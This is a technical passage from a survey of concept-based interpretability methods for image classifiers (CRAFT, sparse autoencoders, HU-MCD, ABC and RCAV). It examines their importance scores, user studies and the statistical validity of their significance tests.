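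The restrictions affect what a method can find. PCA looks for directions in which activations vary, so it may miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog. Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes. These are their results for the layer before the logits in a ResNet-50:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of amounts equal to zero | Change in directions between subsets of the data |
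|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

They recommend NMF as the best compromise. In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with three networks, on ImageNet pictures and skin lesions, and also chose NMF. K-means had the most stable directions every time and PCA the least stable. K-means may have scored best partly because stability was measured by the angles between directions. Cluster centres are averages of non-negative activations, so even quite different centres can point in similar directions.

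The framework measures a concept's importance by applying the attribution methods behind heatmaps to concept amounts instead of pixels. The gradient of the logit with respect to $u_i$ is the sensitivity used in TCAV, multiplied by the length of the concept's direction vector. Other attribution methods give new importance scores. Occlusion, for example, sets one concept amount to zero and measures how far the logit falls.

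In the penultimate layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activation. With $w_k$ as the weights of class $k$, the reconstructed activation gives

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_i u_i \,(v_i \cdot w_k)$$

Removing concept $i$ therefore lowers the logit by exactly $u_i (v_i \cdot w_k)$, whatever else is present. Fel and colleagues prove that any score that ranks concepts by this contribution is optimal for the deletion and insertion tests. Four techniques do so:

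- occlusion
- gradient times input, which multiplies each amount by its gradient
- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from zero
- RISE, which averages the output over random masks

The same four are optimal for a third measure, the correlation between the summed importance of randomly removed concepts and the resulting fall in the logit.

TCAV sensitivity isn't among them because it ignores the amounts, and the Sobol index can fail because it ignores signs. An example with three concepts shows both problems.

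| Concept | Amount | Logit change per unit | Contribution | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.18 |
| C | 2 | −2 | −4 | 0.32 |

The best deletion order is A, B, C. Ranking by gradient would put B first, although removing A lowers the logit more. Ranking by Sobol index would delete C second, which raises the logit by 4. If every contribution were positive, the Sobol order would also be optimal. The gradient in this layer is the same for every picture, so noisy gradients, the original argument for Sobol indices, aren't an issue here.

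The proof depends on the weighted sum, so it doesn't cover earlier layers, where Fel and colleagues found that importance scores were generally less faithful. It also applies only to the reconstructed activation. NMF reconstructed the ResNet-50's activations with a relative error of 0.57, so a ranking can be optimal for the reconstruction and still miss something that affects the real logit.

Scoring each picture separately also helps explain mistakes. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. The network was right only 40% of the time when the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects. It also classified an orange as a lemon, which Fel and colleagues attribute to their similar peel.

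### Sparse autoencoders on patch activations

In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained much larger dictionaries with sparse autoencoders, mostly on vision transformers. These networks divide a picture into a grid of squares and compute an activation for each square, so an analyst gets patch activations without cropping. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simple version. It converts a patch activation $x$ of 768 numbers into 8,192 amounts $z$, then back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

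$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus 0.01 times the average amount, which pushes most amounts towards zero. Only the amounts have to be non-negative, so unlike NMF, the method also works on layers with negative activations.

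CRAFT fits 25 concepts to one class, while a sparse autoencoder usually learns thousands of features from varied pictures. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used 100 million patch activations. *CFM* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to each patch of CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text. It displays the feature activations across the patch grid as a heatmap, without needing implicit differentiation. In *SALVE* (2025), the features of two classifiers were largely specific to one class, such as "church" or "English springer".

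For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers annotated about 6,600 features across all layers of three transformers. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than individual neurons. One feature in the earliest layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted inside one square of the grid that divides the image. A fixed grid can hide a concept by cutting through it, as in SPACE.

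Researchers usually show what a feature means by displaying the patches where it is strongest. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this can fail when a feature isn't tied to one location. Transformers pass information between patches, so the patch where a feature is strongest may not contain what triggered it.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that standard training of sparse autoencoders can also break one concept into several features, because it treats patches as independent even though neighbouring patches often show the same object. Their version accounts for spatial relationships between patches. On synthetic data, it recovered concepts better than standard autoencoders in 96% of comparisons on average, but it reconstructed fine spatial detail less well.

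### Sampling error and significance

A Sobol index is an estimate from a limited number of masks. CRAFT uses the Jansen estimator, which compares the outputs $y_j$ and $y_j^{(i)}$ for $N$ pairs of masks that differ only in the value for concept $i$:

$$\hat{S}_i^T = \frac{1}{2N\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(y)} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(y_j - y_j^{(i)}\big)^2$$

In the example with $y = u_1 u_2$, 32 independent random pairs would estimate the total index of 0.57 with a standard error of about 0.18, even if the variance of the output were known exactly. The framework's experiments set the number of designs, which determines the number of masks, to 32. CRAFT draws its masks from a sequence that covers the range more evenly than random numbers, which usually reduces the error. Neither paper reports confidence intervals for individual indices, so a reader can't tell whether two concepts with similar indices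 are in the right order.

More masks would reduce this error, but they wouldn't show whether a concept matters more than a meaningless one. Whenever the output varies, the total indices add up to at least 1, so with 25 concepts, at least one must have an index of 0.04 or more, even if all the directions are random. A significance test would have to compare each index with those of random concepts, as TCAV's two-sample test does. Neither paper includes such a test. The p-values in *CRAFT* all concern people's answers, and the bands around its deletion and insertion curves show the standard deviation over five seeds.

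One of CRAFT's own checks shows why a significance test is needed. Fel and colleagues ran the method on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The concepts looked very different from those of a trained network and mostly grouped crops by colour, which Fel and colleagues count as a pass. But the method still returned three "most relevant" concepts for "chain saw", even though the network was untrained.

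Some later work includes random controls. Hossain and colleagues, who build NMF concepts into the classifier, compare their deletion and insertion results with random removals. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the selected features scored 94.1% at reproducing the behaviour of an ordinary vision transformer, while randomly chosen features scored 30.2%. These comparisons are evidence that a ranking as a whole is better than chance, but they don't give a p-value for any single concept. Such p-values would also need correcting for the thousands of features tested.

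## Segments chosen by a segmentation model or by activations (HU-MCD and ABC)

CRAFT's random crops need no grey padding, but a crop can cut through an object or include several at once, so people may struggle to see what a group of crops has in common. Segments with clean outlines are easier to interpret, but they may not match the parts of the picture that the network responds to. Two recent methods address this problem differently. Human-Understandable Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (HU-MCD) takes its segments from a separate network that outlines objects, while Activation-Based Concepts (ABC) uses the classifier's own activations to choose which parts of a picture to crop.

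### Outlines from the Segment Anything Model

Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, trained a network, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), to outline objects without naming them. SAM produces up to three nested masks from a single point, since a point on a tyre could indicate the tyre, the wheel or the whole van. To segment a whole picture, they prompted SAM with a 32 by 32 grid of points and removed unreliable and duplicate masks, which left about 100 per picture.

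*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use SAM for concept explanations. Its method scores each segment of one picture by its Shapley value, which is the segment's average effect on the class probability over different combinations of visible segments. Suppose the probability of "police van" is 0.1 with nothing visible, 0.5 with only the wheel, 0.3 with only the lettering and 0.9 with both. The wheel adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 after the lettering, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The lettering's value is 0.3.

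Computing these values with the original network took more than 24 hours per picture. Sun and colleagues therefore train a small substitute network for each picture, which shares the original's last layer and reduces the time to about four minutes. When they revealed segments in order of importance, the area under the probability curve on ImageNet was 83.4%, against 76.6% for the best competing method. Six graduate students compared explanations for 200 pictures, with three students judging each picture. At least two of the three agreed on 184 pictures, and they preferred the SAM explanation for 137 of those. The students chose the explanation they found most understandable, which doesn't test whether they understood the network.

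This method doesn't group segments from different pictures, so it can't explain a whole class. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues add the grouping in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, a 2025 conference paper. They run SAM on 400 training pictures per class, take the finest division of each picture, and drop masks that cover less than 1% of it. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that limit is about the area of a square 22 pixels wide. They set the number of concepts for a class to the average number of segments per picture, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it.

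### Hiding the rest of the picture

To compute a segment's activation, HU-MCD has to hide everything around it. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) explains why painting the surroundings black or grey is risky. Some networks label a picture with scattered black squares as a crossword because it resembles one. The shape of a painted area can also reveal what it hides, as when a black patch has the outline of sunglasses.

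Their alternative, layer masking, passes the mask through the network along with the picture. Before each convolutional layer, it fills a narrow border outside the visible region with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't respond to an artificial edge. After the layer, it discards the outputs that depend only on hidden positions. The final pooling then averages only the remaining positions, which keeps small segments on the same scale as whole pictures. For example, if four positions hold 6, 2, 0 and 0 and the last two are hidden, the average is 4 instead of 2.

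Balasubramanian and Feizi removed random 16-pixel-wide squares from ImageNet images and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy as the removed share grew. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.58 with layer masking, 0.24 with grey fill and 0.18 with black fill. They also masked whole objects, then cut each mask into four pieces and rearranged the pieces to make its outline unrecognisable. The resulting accuracies suggested that the network relied least on the mask's shape with layer masking.

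Grobrügge and colleagues changed this technique because a concept's shape is often useful. SAM's mask for a tyre ends exactly at the tyre's edge, and filling the border with similar values could erase the outline. So they leave the first layer unmasked, which lets its filters reach a narrow band around the segment. A large background segment could then reveal the outline of the object in front of it, so for masks that cover more than 25% of the picture, they shrink the visible region by the width of the filter. Smaller background segments can still reveal such outlines. If a piece of sky that covers 20% of the picture carries the outline of an aircraft's tail, HU-MCD may treat part of the tail's effect as an effect of sky.

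### Dividing the logit among subspaces

HU-MCD takes its definition of a concept from *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023), which represents each concept by a subspace of the activation space instead of a single direction. A subspace can contain many directions. The subspace for wheels, for example, might include one direction for the tyre and another for the hubcap.

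MCD and HU-MCD both find concept subspaces by sparse subspace clustering, which approximates each activation by a weighted sum of a few others. Activations that can replace one another in such sums go into the same cluster. For example, (1, 0) and (10, 0) belong together because one is a multiple of the other, although k-means might separate them because they are far apart. PCA then finds each cluster's main directions, which define the concept's subspace. MCD clusters the activations at single grid positions of whole images, whereas HU-MCD clusters the activations of segments.

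In the last layer before the logits, the subspaces divide the activation $a$ into one part $a^{(l)}$ for each of $n$ concepts and a remainder $a^{\perp}$, which is perpendicular to all of them. The logit is a weighted sum of $a$, so it divides in the same way:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_k \cdot a^{(l)} + w_k \cdot a^{\perp}$$

Here $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. Each product is the relevance of a concept in one picture. The relevances, the remainder and the constant add up exactly to the logit, which is the completeness relation.

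Suppose a layer has four numbers. The wheel concept spans the plane of the first two, the lettering concept has the direction (0, 1, 1, 0), and neither concept uses the fourth. The activation is (2, 3, 1, 4), the weights for "police van" are (1, 0.5, 2, −0.5), and the constant is 0.5.

| Part | Share of the activation | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 3.0 |
| Lettering | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2.5 |
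| Remainder | (0, 0, 0, 4) | −2.0 |
| Constant | | 0.5 |
| Logit | | 4.0 |

Vielhaben and colleagues give a real example from the same class. They describe its five concepts roughly as windows and livery, livery, blue lights, building, and tyres. All five raised the logit in that picture, while the remainder, mostly background, lowered it.

For a whole class, they measure how much of the weight vector the concepts cover:

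$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_k^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert w_k \rVert^2}$$

where $w_k^{\perp}$ is the part of the weights perpendicular to every concept. In the toy layer, $\eta$ is $1 - 0.25/5.5$, or about 0.95. The concepts look almost complete, yet the remainder still lowers this picture's logit by 2, because the picture contains a lot of the fourth number. An analyst therefore needs to check the remainder for each picture as well as $\eta$.

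The completeness relation is also limited evidence for the concepts, because the parts add up to the logit for any set of subspaces, even random ones. The remainder includes whatever the concepts miss. Only a small remainder is informative, and adding directions shrinks it automatically. A random subspace with $d$ dimensions in a layer of $F$ numbers covers $d/F$ of the squared weights on average. On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts with about 44 directions each, or about 212 directions in a layer of 2,048, to reach an $\eta$ of 0.5. A random subspace of that size would cover about 10%, so the MCD concepts clearly do better than chance.

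PCA needed about 147 concepts to reach the same coverage, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD is about 30 times more concise. But MCD's list is shorter because each of its concepts contains many directions, while each PCA concept is a single direction, and PCA used fewer directions in total. A few example pictures also can't confirm that all 44 directions in an MCD concept represent the same visual feature.

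### Recognising and deleting HU-MCD's concepts

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in an online study with 41 participants. Each participant saw 15 pictures, five per method, and did the same matching task as in the ICE study, except that participants who were unsure could choose up to three of the five sets, or none. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described these in one or two words. The researchers used word vectors to measure how similar the descriptions were.

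| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable, with a description unique within the question | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD's advantage over each rival in correct matches has a p-value below 0.001. The researchers report twelve pairwise t-tests and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. HU-MCD's advantages in matching and recognisability would still be significant, but two of its four advantages in the descriptions would not be, including the difference between 0.28 and 0.29. MCD's low matching score fits the researchers' observation that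 its concepts look alike, so people can recognise one but can't tell it from the others.

The study is good evidence that people can read HU-MCD's concepts more easily. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM for this, but HU-MCD also differs from ACE in its masking and clustering. Running HU-MCD with superpixels instead of SAM's segments would show how much of its 27-point advantage over ACE comes from SAM.

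The deletion test removed concepts from 500 validation pictures in order of relevance and measured accuracy against the share of deleted pixels. This accounts for the area each concept covers, which ACE's original experiment ignored. Accuracy fell fastest with HU-MCD. In the reverse test, which started from a hidden picture and revealed concepts, ACE did little better than a random order, and HU-MCD did better than MCD or about as well.

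ACE had a disadvantage in this test because it uses TCAV scores to rank concepts once for the whole class, while the other two methods rank them separately for each picture. A steep fall can also come from concepts that are too broad, and some of HU-MCD's concepts are entire objects. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that a single concept covering the entire object would produce the steepest fall, though an analyst would learn no more from it than from a heatmap.

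### Human outlines and the network's features

SAM has no list of categories, but its training data reflect human choices. Mintun and colleagues asked annotators to start with the most prominent objects. They suggested outlining objects the annotators could name or describe, but didn't collect the names. Grobrügge and colleagues see this human influence as an advantage and say it explains why people can tell HU-MCD's concepts apart.

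Vielhaben and colleagues, whose work HU-MCD builds on, object to ACE because its segments don't depend on the network and so may not match anything it uses. They also warn that forcing an explanation to be interpretable can make a network appear more interpretable than it is. Both objections apply to HU-MCD. *FACE* (2025) likewise calls it "fundamentally flawed" to assume that a network relies on features people find intuitive, and proposes an NMF method that also requires the concepts to preserve the network's predictions.

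Human influence on HU-MCD is limited to the segments' outlines. The network's activations determine which segments belong together, and its weights determine their relevance. If the segments miss something the network uses, its effect may show up in the remainder. HU-MCD can still find concepts that people wouldn't expect to matter. For the class "tailed frog", it found a concept of human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in the pictures.

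But the remainder measures only what lies outside the concepts' subspaces. Suppose a network recognises police vans by a fine pattern of reflections that appears mostly on tyres. The tyre segments would contain the pattern, the tyre subspace would probably include its direction, and HU-MCD would give tyres a high importance score. The remainder would be small and the user study would give good results, yet the explanation would identify the wrong feature. Grobrügge and colleagues acknowledge that segments that are similar to a network may not look similar to people, but only as a reason why some concepts look incoherent. They don't consider concepts that look coherent but are misleading. Running HU-MCD on a network trained to rely on a known texture would test this directly.

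*ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a rival method based on sparse autoencoders, reports a related weakness in HU-MCD. HU-MCD typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but has difficulty with textures, colours and subtypes. The autoencoder features distinguish commercial from military aircraft, and landing from flying. *ConceptScope* also criticises HU-MCD for lacking a formal way to measure how a concept relates to a class, but this criticism is hard to reconcile with HU-MCD's relevance scores.

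Evaluation methods can add to the problem. One test in *ConEx* measures how well each explanation's location matches object regions that people have marked. An explanation could score well by matching those regions even where the network responds to something else.

### Crops that follow the feature maps (ABC)

In their 2026 workshop paper *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues use no outside segmentation model. They start from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer for 500 pictures of a class. They then cluster each picture's maps, because many highlight the same place, and average each cluster, which leaves three to eight maps per picture.

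ABC then applies SLIC, the superpixel algorithm from ACE, to each averaged map instead of to the picture. It marks the top 5% of the map's values as active and looks for the segment that contains the most active area and the least inactive area. The smallest rectangle around this segment becomes the crop. The crops can have any proportions. Convolutional layers accept inputs of any size, so ABC runs the crops through the network at their original size and avoids the padding and stretching that affect ACE.

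NMF turns the crops into concepts. ABC tries different numbers of concepts, from 7 to 20 in the experiments, and chooses the number that makes the activations of each concept's 50 strongest crops most similar. It then drops concepts with an average similarity below 0.5 and merges concepts whose CAVs have a similarity above 0.85, which leaves 4 to 12 concepts per class. For "volcano", these steps removed one confusing group and merged two groups of clouds and smoke. Bianchi and colleagues set both thresholds by looking at examples and acknowledge that they have no systematic way to choose them.

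ABC selects areas with high activations, but a feature map can be highly active even when the class's weight for that map is zero. The claim that ABC ignores areas the network doesn't use for its prediction is therefore too strong. SPACE's Grad-CAM ranking has faults, but it does include the gradient of the class logit. ABC relies on the importance score to determine whether the network uses the selected areas.

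An analyst can score ABC's concepts with any method that works with example images. ABC computes each CAV as the difference between the average activation of a concept's crops and that of 500 random pictures, then passes it to TCAV or Visual-TCAV. TCAV is a poor choice for two of the three networks in the experiments, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, because at their last convolutional layer a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. Visual-TCAV accounts for the size of the effect by multiplying each feature map's contribution to the logit by the matching entry of the CAV and summing the results. If the random pictures are complete photographs, ABC also has the control problem that SPACE avoids by using random patches.

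The explanations are useful for studying mistakes. VGG-16 classified one picture of a volcano as "traffic light". The most important concept was traffic lights hanging from cables, which the concept map placed on electricity cables in the picture. The second most important was cars on a road. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few volcanoes near cities. Removing the cables from the picture would test whether they contributed to the mistake.

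### Matching and removing ABC's concepts

The user study compared ABC with CRAFT. Participants saw an example image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. They each answered 20 questions per method and earned half a point for choosing two groups if one was correct. The researchers excluded one of the 217 participants, who did worse than guessing. Scores averaged 94.9% for ABC and 69.3% for CRAFT (p ≤ 0.001, Welch's t-test). Welch's test treats the two sets of scores as independent, but they come from the same people, so a paired test would suit the design better. The gap is more than ten standard errors under either calculation.

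The cause of the gap is less certain. CRAFT's ten concepts per class sometimes overlapped, so a question could offer two nearly identical groups. Bianchi and colleagues mention this redundancy as a possible explanation. ABC had already merged similar concepts and dropped incoherent ones, which makes its questions easier regardless of how the crops were chosen. Applying the same steps to CRAFT's concepts would show whether crops guided by activations are better than random ones.

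The researchers ran the removal experiment on 5,000 pictures from ten classes. They zeroed the pixels in the top 5% of a concept's map and measured the fall in the logit. The logit fell in the order each method predicted, and removing ABC's most important concept caused a larger fall than removing CRAFT's. Otherwise the two methods performed similarly, and the researchers claim only comparable fidelity. Zeroing pixels leaves artificial holes in the picture, as in ACE's deletion test.

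### What the user-study p-values test

All the p-values for HU-MCD and ABC come from studies of human participants. Their null hypothesis is that participants match or describe concepts equally well with either method. A test of a concept's importance has a different null hypothesis, such as that tyres affect the "police van" logit no more than a random concept does. As with ACE's questionnaires, participants could give the same answers even if the network ignored the concept.

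Vielhaben and colleagues used p-values for individual concepts only in their ACE baseline, where they dropped concepts that failed a comparison with random images at the 0.05 level. A similar test for HU-MCD could build subspaces from random groups of segments of the same class, with the same number of segments and dimensions as the real concept. The p-value for tyres would be the share of random groups whose subspaces cover at least as much of the class's weights as the tyre subspace does. Grobrügge and colleagues report no such test for HU-MCD, and Bianchi and colleagues report none for ABC.

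## False positives on unrelated concepts and a permutation test (RCAV)

ABC already passes its CAVs to TCAV, so an analyst who wanted a p-value for one of ABC's concepts would probably start with TCAV's t-test. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried that test on classes that seemed unrelated to the concepts, and every result was significant. Their alternative, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), changes both the score and the test.

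### A finite step and a shuffle

RCAV uses relative CAVs, trained on 100 to 300 pictures per concept, so the CAV for red separates red from green, blue and yellow.

TCAV's sensitivity describes an infinitely small step along the CAV. RCAV takes a step of fixed length $\alpha$ and measures how far the class probability moves:

$$s_{C,k}(x) = p_k\big(h(x) + \alpha v_C\big) - p_k\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the picture's activation, $v_C$ is the CAV with length 1, and $p_k$ is the probability that the rest of the network gives to class $k$. Pfau and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ in their main experiments. For a whole class, they take the share of pictures whose probability doesn't fall and subtract 0.5:

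$$S_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : s_{C,k}(x) \ge 0\}|}{|X_k|} - 0.5$$

If the step raises the probability for 40 of 50 pictures, the class score is 0.3. Like the TCAV score, the class score does not depend on the size of the changes.

RCAV tests the score with a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. It shuffles the concept labels, so the label "red" now belongs to a random selection of the same pictures. A classifier trained on the shuffled labels gives a new vector, which separates the pictures only by accident, and RCAV computes the vector's class score in the usual way. After $N$ shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from zero as the real one.

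Pfau and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction and stop shuffling once a concept can no longer pass. With 20 tests, for example, they can stop after two shuffled scores match the real one, because 2/500 is already above 0.05/20. They report that RCAV ran about four times as fast as TCAV on average.

### Colours for aprons, textures for sharks

A negative control is a case where a sound test should find nothing. Pfau and colleagues ran two on GoogLeNet. They tested textures on the class "great white shark" and colours on "apron", the first class in ImageNet's order that seemed unrelated to colour. They counted every significant result as a false positive.

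| Control | TCAV with t-test, before and after correction | RCAV before correction | RCAV after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour for "apron" | 100%, 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Texture for "great white shark" | 100%, 100% | 13% | 0% |

They tested each concept at five layers. The percentages are consistent with 20 tests for aprons (four colours) and 15 for sharks (three textures). If so, RCAV without correction gave one false positive for aprons and two for sharks. A 5% threshold would produce two or more false positives in 15 independent tests about 17% of the time, so the 13% rate for sharks doesn't indicate a fault. But there are too few tests to establish that the true rate is 5%.

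The two methods also differ in their scores, so Pfau and colleagues repeated the shark control with every combination of score and test, without correction. One of the tests compared the concept with random vectors instead of vectors fitted to shuffled labels.

| Test | With RCAV's score | With TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| T-test | 93% | 100% |

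The t-test performs badly with either score. Replacing it with a permutation test isn't enough on its own, because with TCAV's score, 60% of the results would still have been significant.

These are false positives only if the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. Pfau and colleagues chose the controls by intuition and acknowledge that they don't know whether it does. A network might recognise a shark partly by its smooth grey skin. A step towards "striped" would then lower the shark probability in most pictures, and a significant result from a two-sided test would be correct. They considered using an untrained network, where the answer is known, but its CAVs are often less accurate, so the result might not apply to trained networks. A network trained on shuffled class labels, like the one Rahman and colleagues used for melanoma, would be a firmer control.

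A test that never called any concept significant would also have a 0% false positive rate on these controls. To check that RCAV still detects real effects, Pfau and colleagues repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments. The t-test called every concept significant at every layer, while RCAV called only some of them significant. Nobody knows the right answers in these experiments, for instance whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras, so the concepts RCAV rejected could be real effects that it missed.

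The permutation test cannot detect a real effect when the model has two classes and only a weighted sum follows the chosen layer. Every vector, including the shuffled ones, then scores 0.5 or −0.5, so the p-value is always 1. A single TCAV run at such a layer similarly scores either 0 or 1.

### Textured clothes and tissue contrast

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether RCAV can predict how a network will respond to a change in a single image. They built two datasets in which they could alter one feature of an image without changing the rest, then trained an Inception-V3 network on each.

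The first, Textured Fashion MNIST, consists of small pictures of clothes with added textures. In training, every T-shirt had a spiral texture and every ordinary shirt had zigzags. In the test pictures, the researchers gradually blended one texture into another and recorded how the prediction changed. The second uses microscope images of lymph nodes from the public CAMELYON16 collection. The researchers raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network could use contrast as a clue. They later changed the contrast of test images by 3%, a change people can barely see.

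| Measure | RCAV | TCAV | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes: pairs of pictures in the right order of effect | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Clothes: AUROC | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Tissue: pairs of pictures in the right order of effect | 92% | 45% | 50% |
| Tissue: AUROC | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

AUROC is the probability that a picture from the most affected quarter ranks above a picture from the rest. RCAV's result is excellent on tissue and modest on clothes. TCAV's tissue figures come from an early layer. In three deeper layers, TCAV ordered 68% to 70% of the pairs correctly, so the paper's conclusion that TCAV's image-level explanations are no better than chance is too broad. RCAV still did much better in those layers, ordering 83% to 91% correctly.

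TCAV's failure is more likely to come from ignoring the gradient's length than from treating the later part of the network as linear, which is the cause Pfau and colleagues give. They describe TCAV's score in their comparison as a cosine similarity, which discards that length and so can't show that the prediction for one picture is much more sensitive to the concept than the prediction for another. Their check of the step length also suggests that linearity isn't the problem. When they shortened the step from 10 to 0.1, the average change in probability shrank by the same factor of 100, as it would in a linear function, and RCAV still ordered 81% of the tissue pairs correctly. Repeating the comparison with the plain gradient of the probability would show which explanation is right.

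They have a separate explanation for the weaker result on clothes. Adding a texture moved the activations of different pictures in different directions, and the best single vector captured only 24% to 44% of this movement, depending on the layer, compared with 37% to 84% for tissue. But the 37% comes from a layer where RCAV ordered 89% of the tissue pairs correctly, so this can't be the whole reason.

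### Why more runs produce smaller p-values

The t-test rejects the null hypothesis so readily partly because it treats TCAV's runs as independent, even though they all share the same concept examples and class images. The standard error therefore shrinks too much as the number of runs grows.

Suppose the TCAV scores average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 10 runs, $t$ is about 0.3 and the p-value about 0.76. With 500 runs, $t$ is about 2.2 and the p-value about 0.026, which is significant at the 5% level. The 490 extra runs retrain the classifier without adding any striped photographs or zebra images.

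Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, analysed the same mistake in another setting, where researchers compare two learning algorithms by splitting one dataset into training and test sets many times. If each of $n$ results has variance $\delta$ and any two have correlation $\pi$, the variance of their average is

$$\delta\left(\pi + \frac{1 - \pi}{n}\right).$$

Repeating the split more times shrinks only the second term, and the ordinary t-test leaves out the first. In their simulations, the t-test rejected true null hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%.

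In TCAV, even a weak correlation between runs can produce many false positives. Suppose a concept has no effect on average, but the choice of striped photographs and zebra pictures shifts all its scores by a shared amount that has a standard deviation of 0.03. The random photographs add variation with a standard deviation of 0.10 within each run. The correlation between runs is then about 0.08. If the variation is normally distributed, a t-test at the 5% level would reject the true null hypothesis about 14% of the time with 10 runs and 77% of the time with 500.

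Using random concepts instead of 0.5 as the baseline doesn't remove the problem, because the standard error of the concept's own average still shrinks with every run. Larger sets of random photographs don't remove it either, because they reduce only the variation between runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* finds that a CAV's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random photographs.

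A permutation test compares the score with the spread of the shuffled scores, and adding shuffles doesn't narrow that spread. If the shuffled scores are roughly normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.10, about 92% of them are at least as far from 0.5 as a score of 0.51 is. The p-value is therefore about 0.92, and extra shuffles only estimate it more precisely.

### The smallest p-value from 500 shuffles

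RCAV's p-value is $b/N$, where $b$ counts the shuffled scores at least as extreme as the real one. If there are none, the p-value is zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is wrong. The real labelling is itself one of the possible labellings, so no complete list of them could give a probability of zero, and a random sample of the list can't justify a stronger claim. They recommend

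$$p = \frac{b + 1}{N + 1}.$$

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this rule is exact under certain conditions, one of which is that no shuffle repeats the original arrangement. If the software draws shuffles independently, such repeats can occur, and the rule gives a very slightly larger p-value than it should.

For one test the difference hardly matters, but a p-value of zero passes any Bonferroni threshold. If none of ACE's 2,500 clusters had an effect, each would still have a 1 in 501 chance of beating all 500 shuffles, and about five would appear significant after any correction. The add-one rule could only have made RCAV's tests on aprons and sharks stricter, so the 0% figures would not change.

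The rule also limits how many concepts can be tested with a given number of shuffles. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.001996. The Bonferroni threshold for 25 concepts is 0.05/25, or 0.002, so a concept that beats every shuffle just passes. For 26 concepts the threshold is 0.00192, and no concept can pass, however strong its effect. An analyst who tested ACE's 25 clusters of one class at five layers would run 125 tests and need at least 2,499 shuffles for each, or more than 300,000 classifiers in total. Pfau and colleagues note that the worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of layers, since each added layer brings more tests and a stricter threshold for all of them.

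### Clusters from the class being explained

Pfau and colleagues suggest that RCAV could replace TCAV in methods that discover concepts automatically, such as ACE. Whether the p-value would mean much depends on the null hypothesis. Phipson and Smyth explain that shuffling labels tests whether two groups come from the same distribution. For RCAV, the null hypothesis is therefore that the activations of red pictures and other pictures don't differ systematically. This can be false even if red has no effect on the apron class.

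*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) uses a permutation test on the classifier that recognises a concept, to test whether a layer encodes that concept. RCAV shuffles the labels in the same way but uses the class score, which makes the test sensitive to importance. But the shuffled vectors are a fair standard only if an encoded but irrelevant concept would score like a vector fitted to noise, which isn't guaranteed. The red CAV may point in a direction where activations vary widely, and a slight but consistent effect in that direction is enough for an extreme score. This may partly explain why TCAV's score failed 60% of the shark tests even with shuffled labels.

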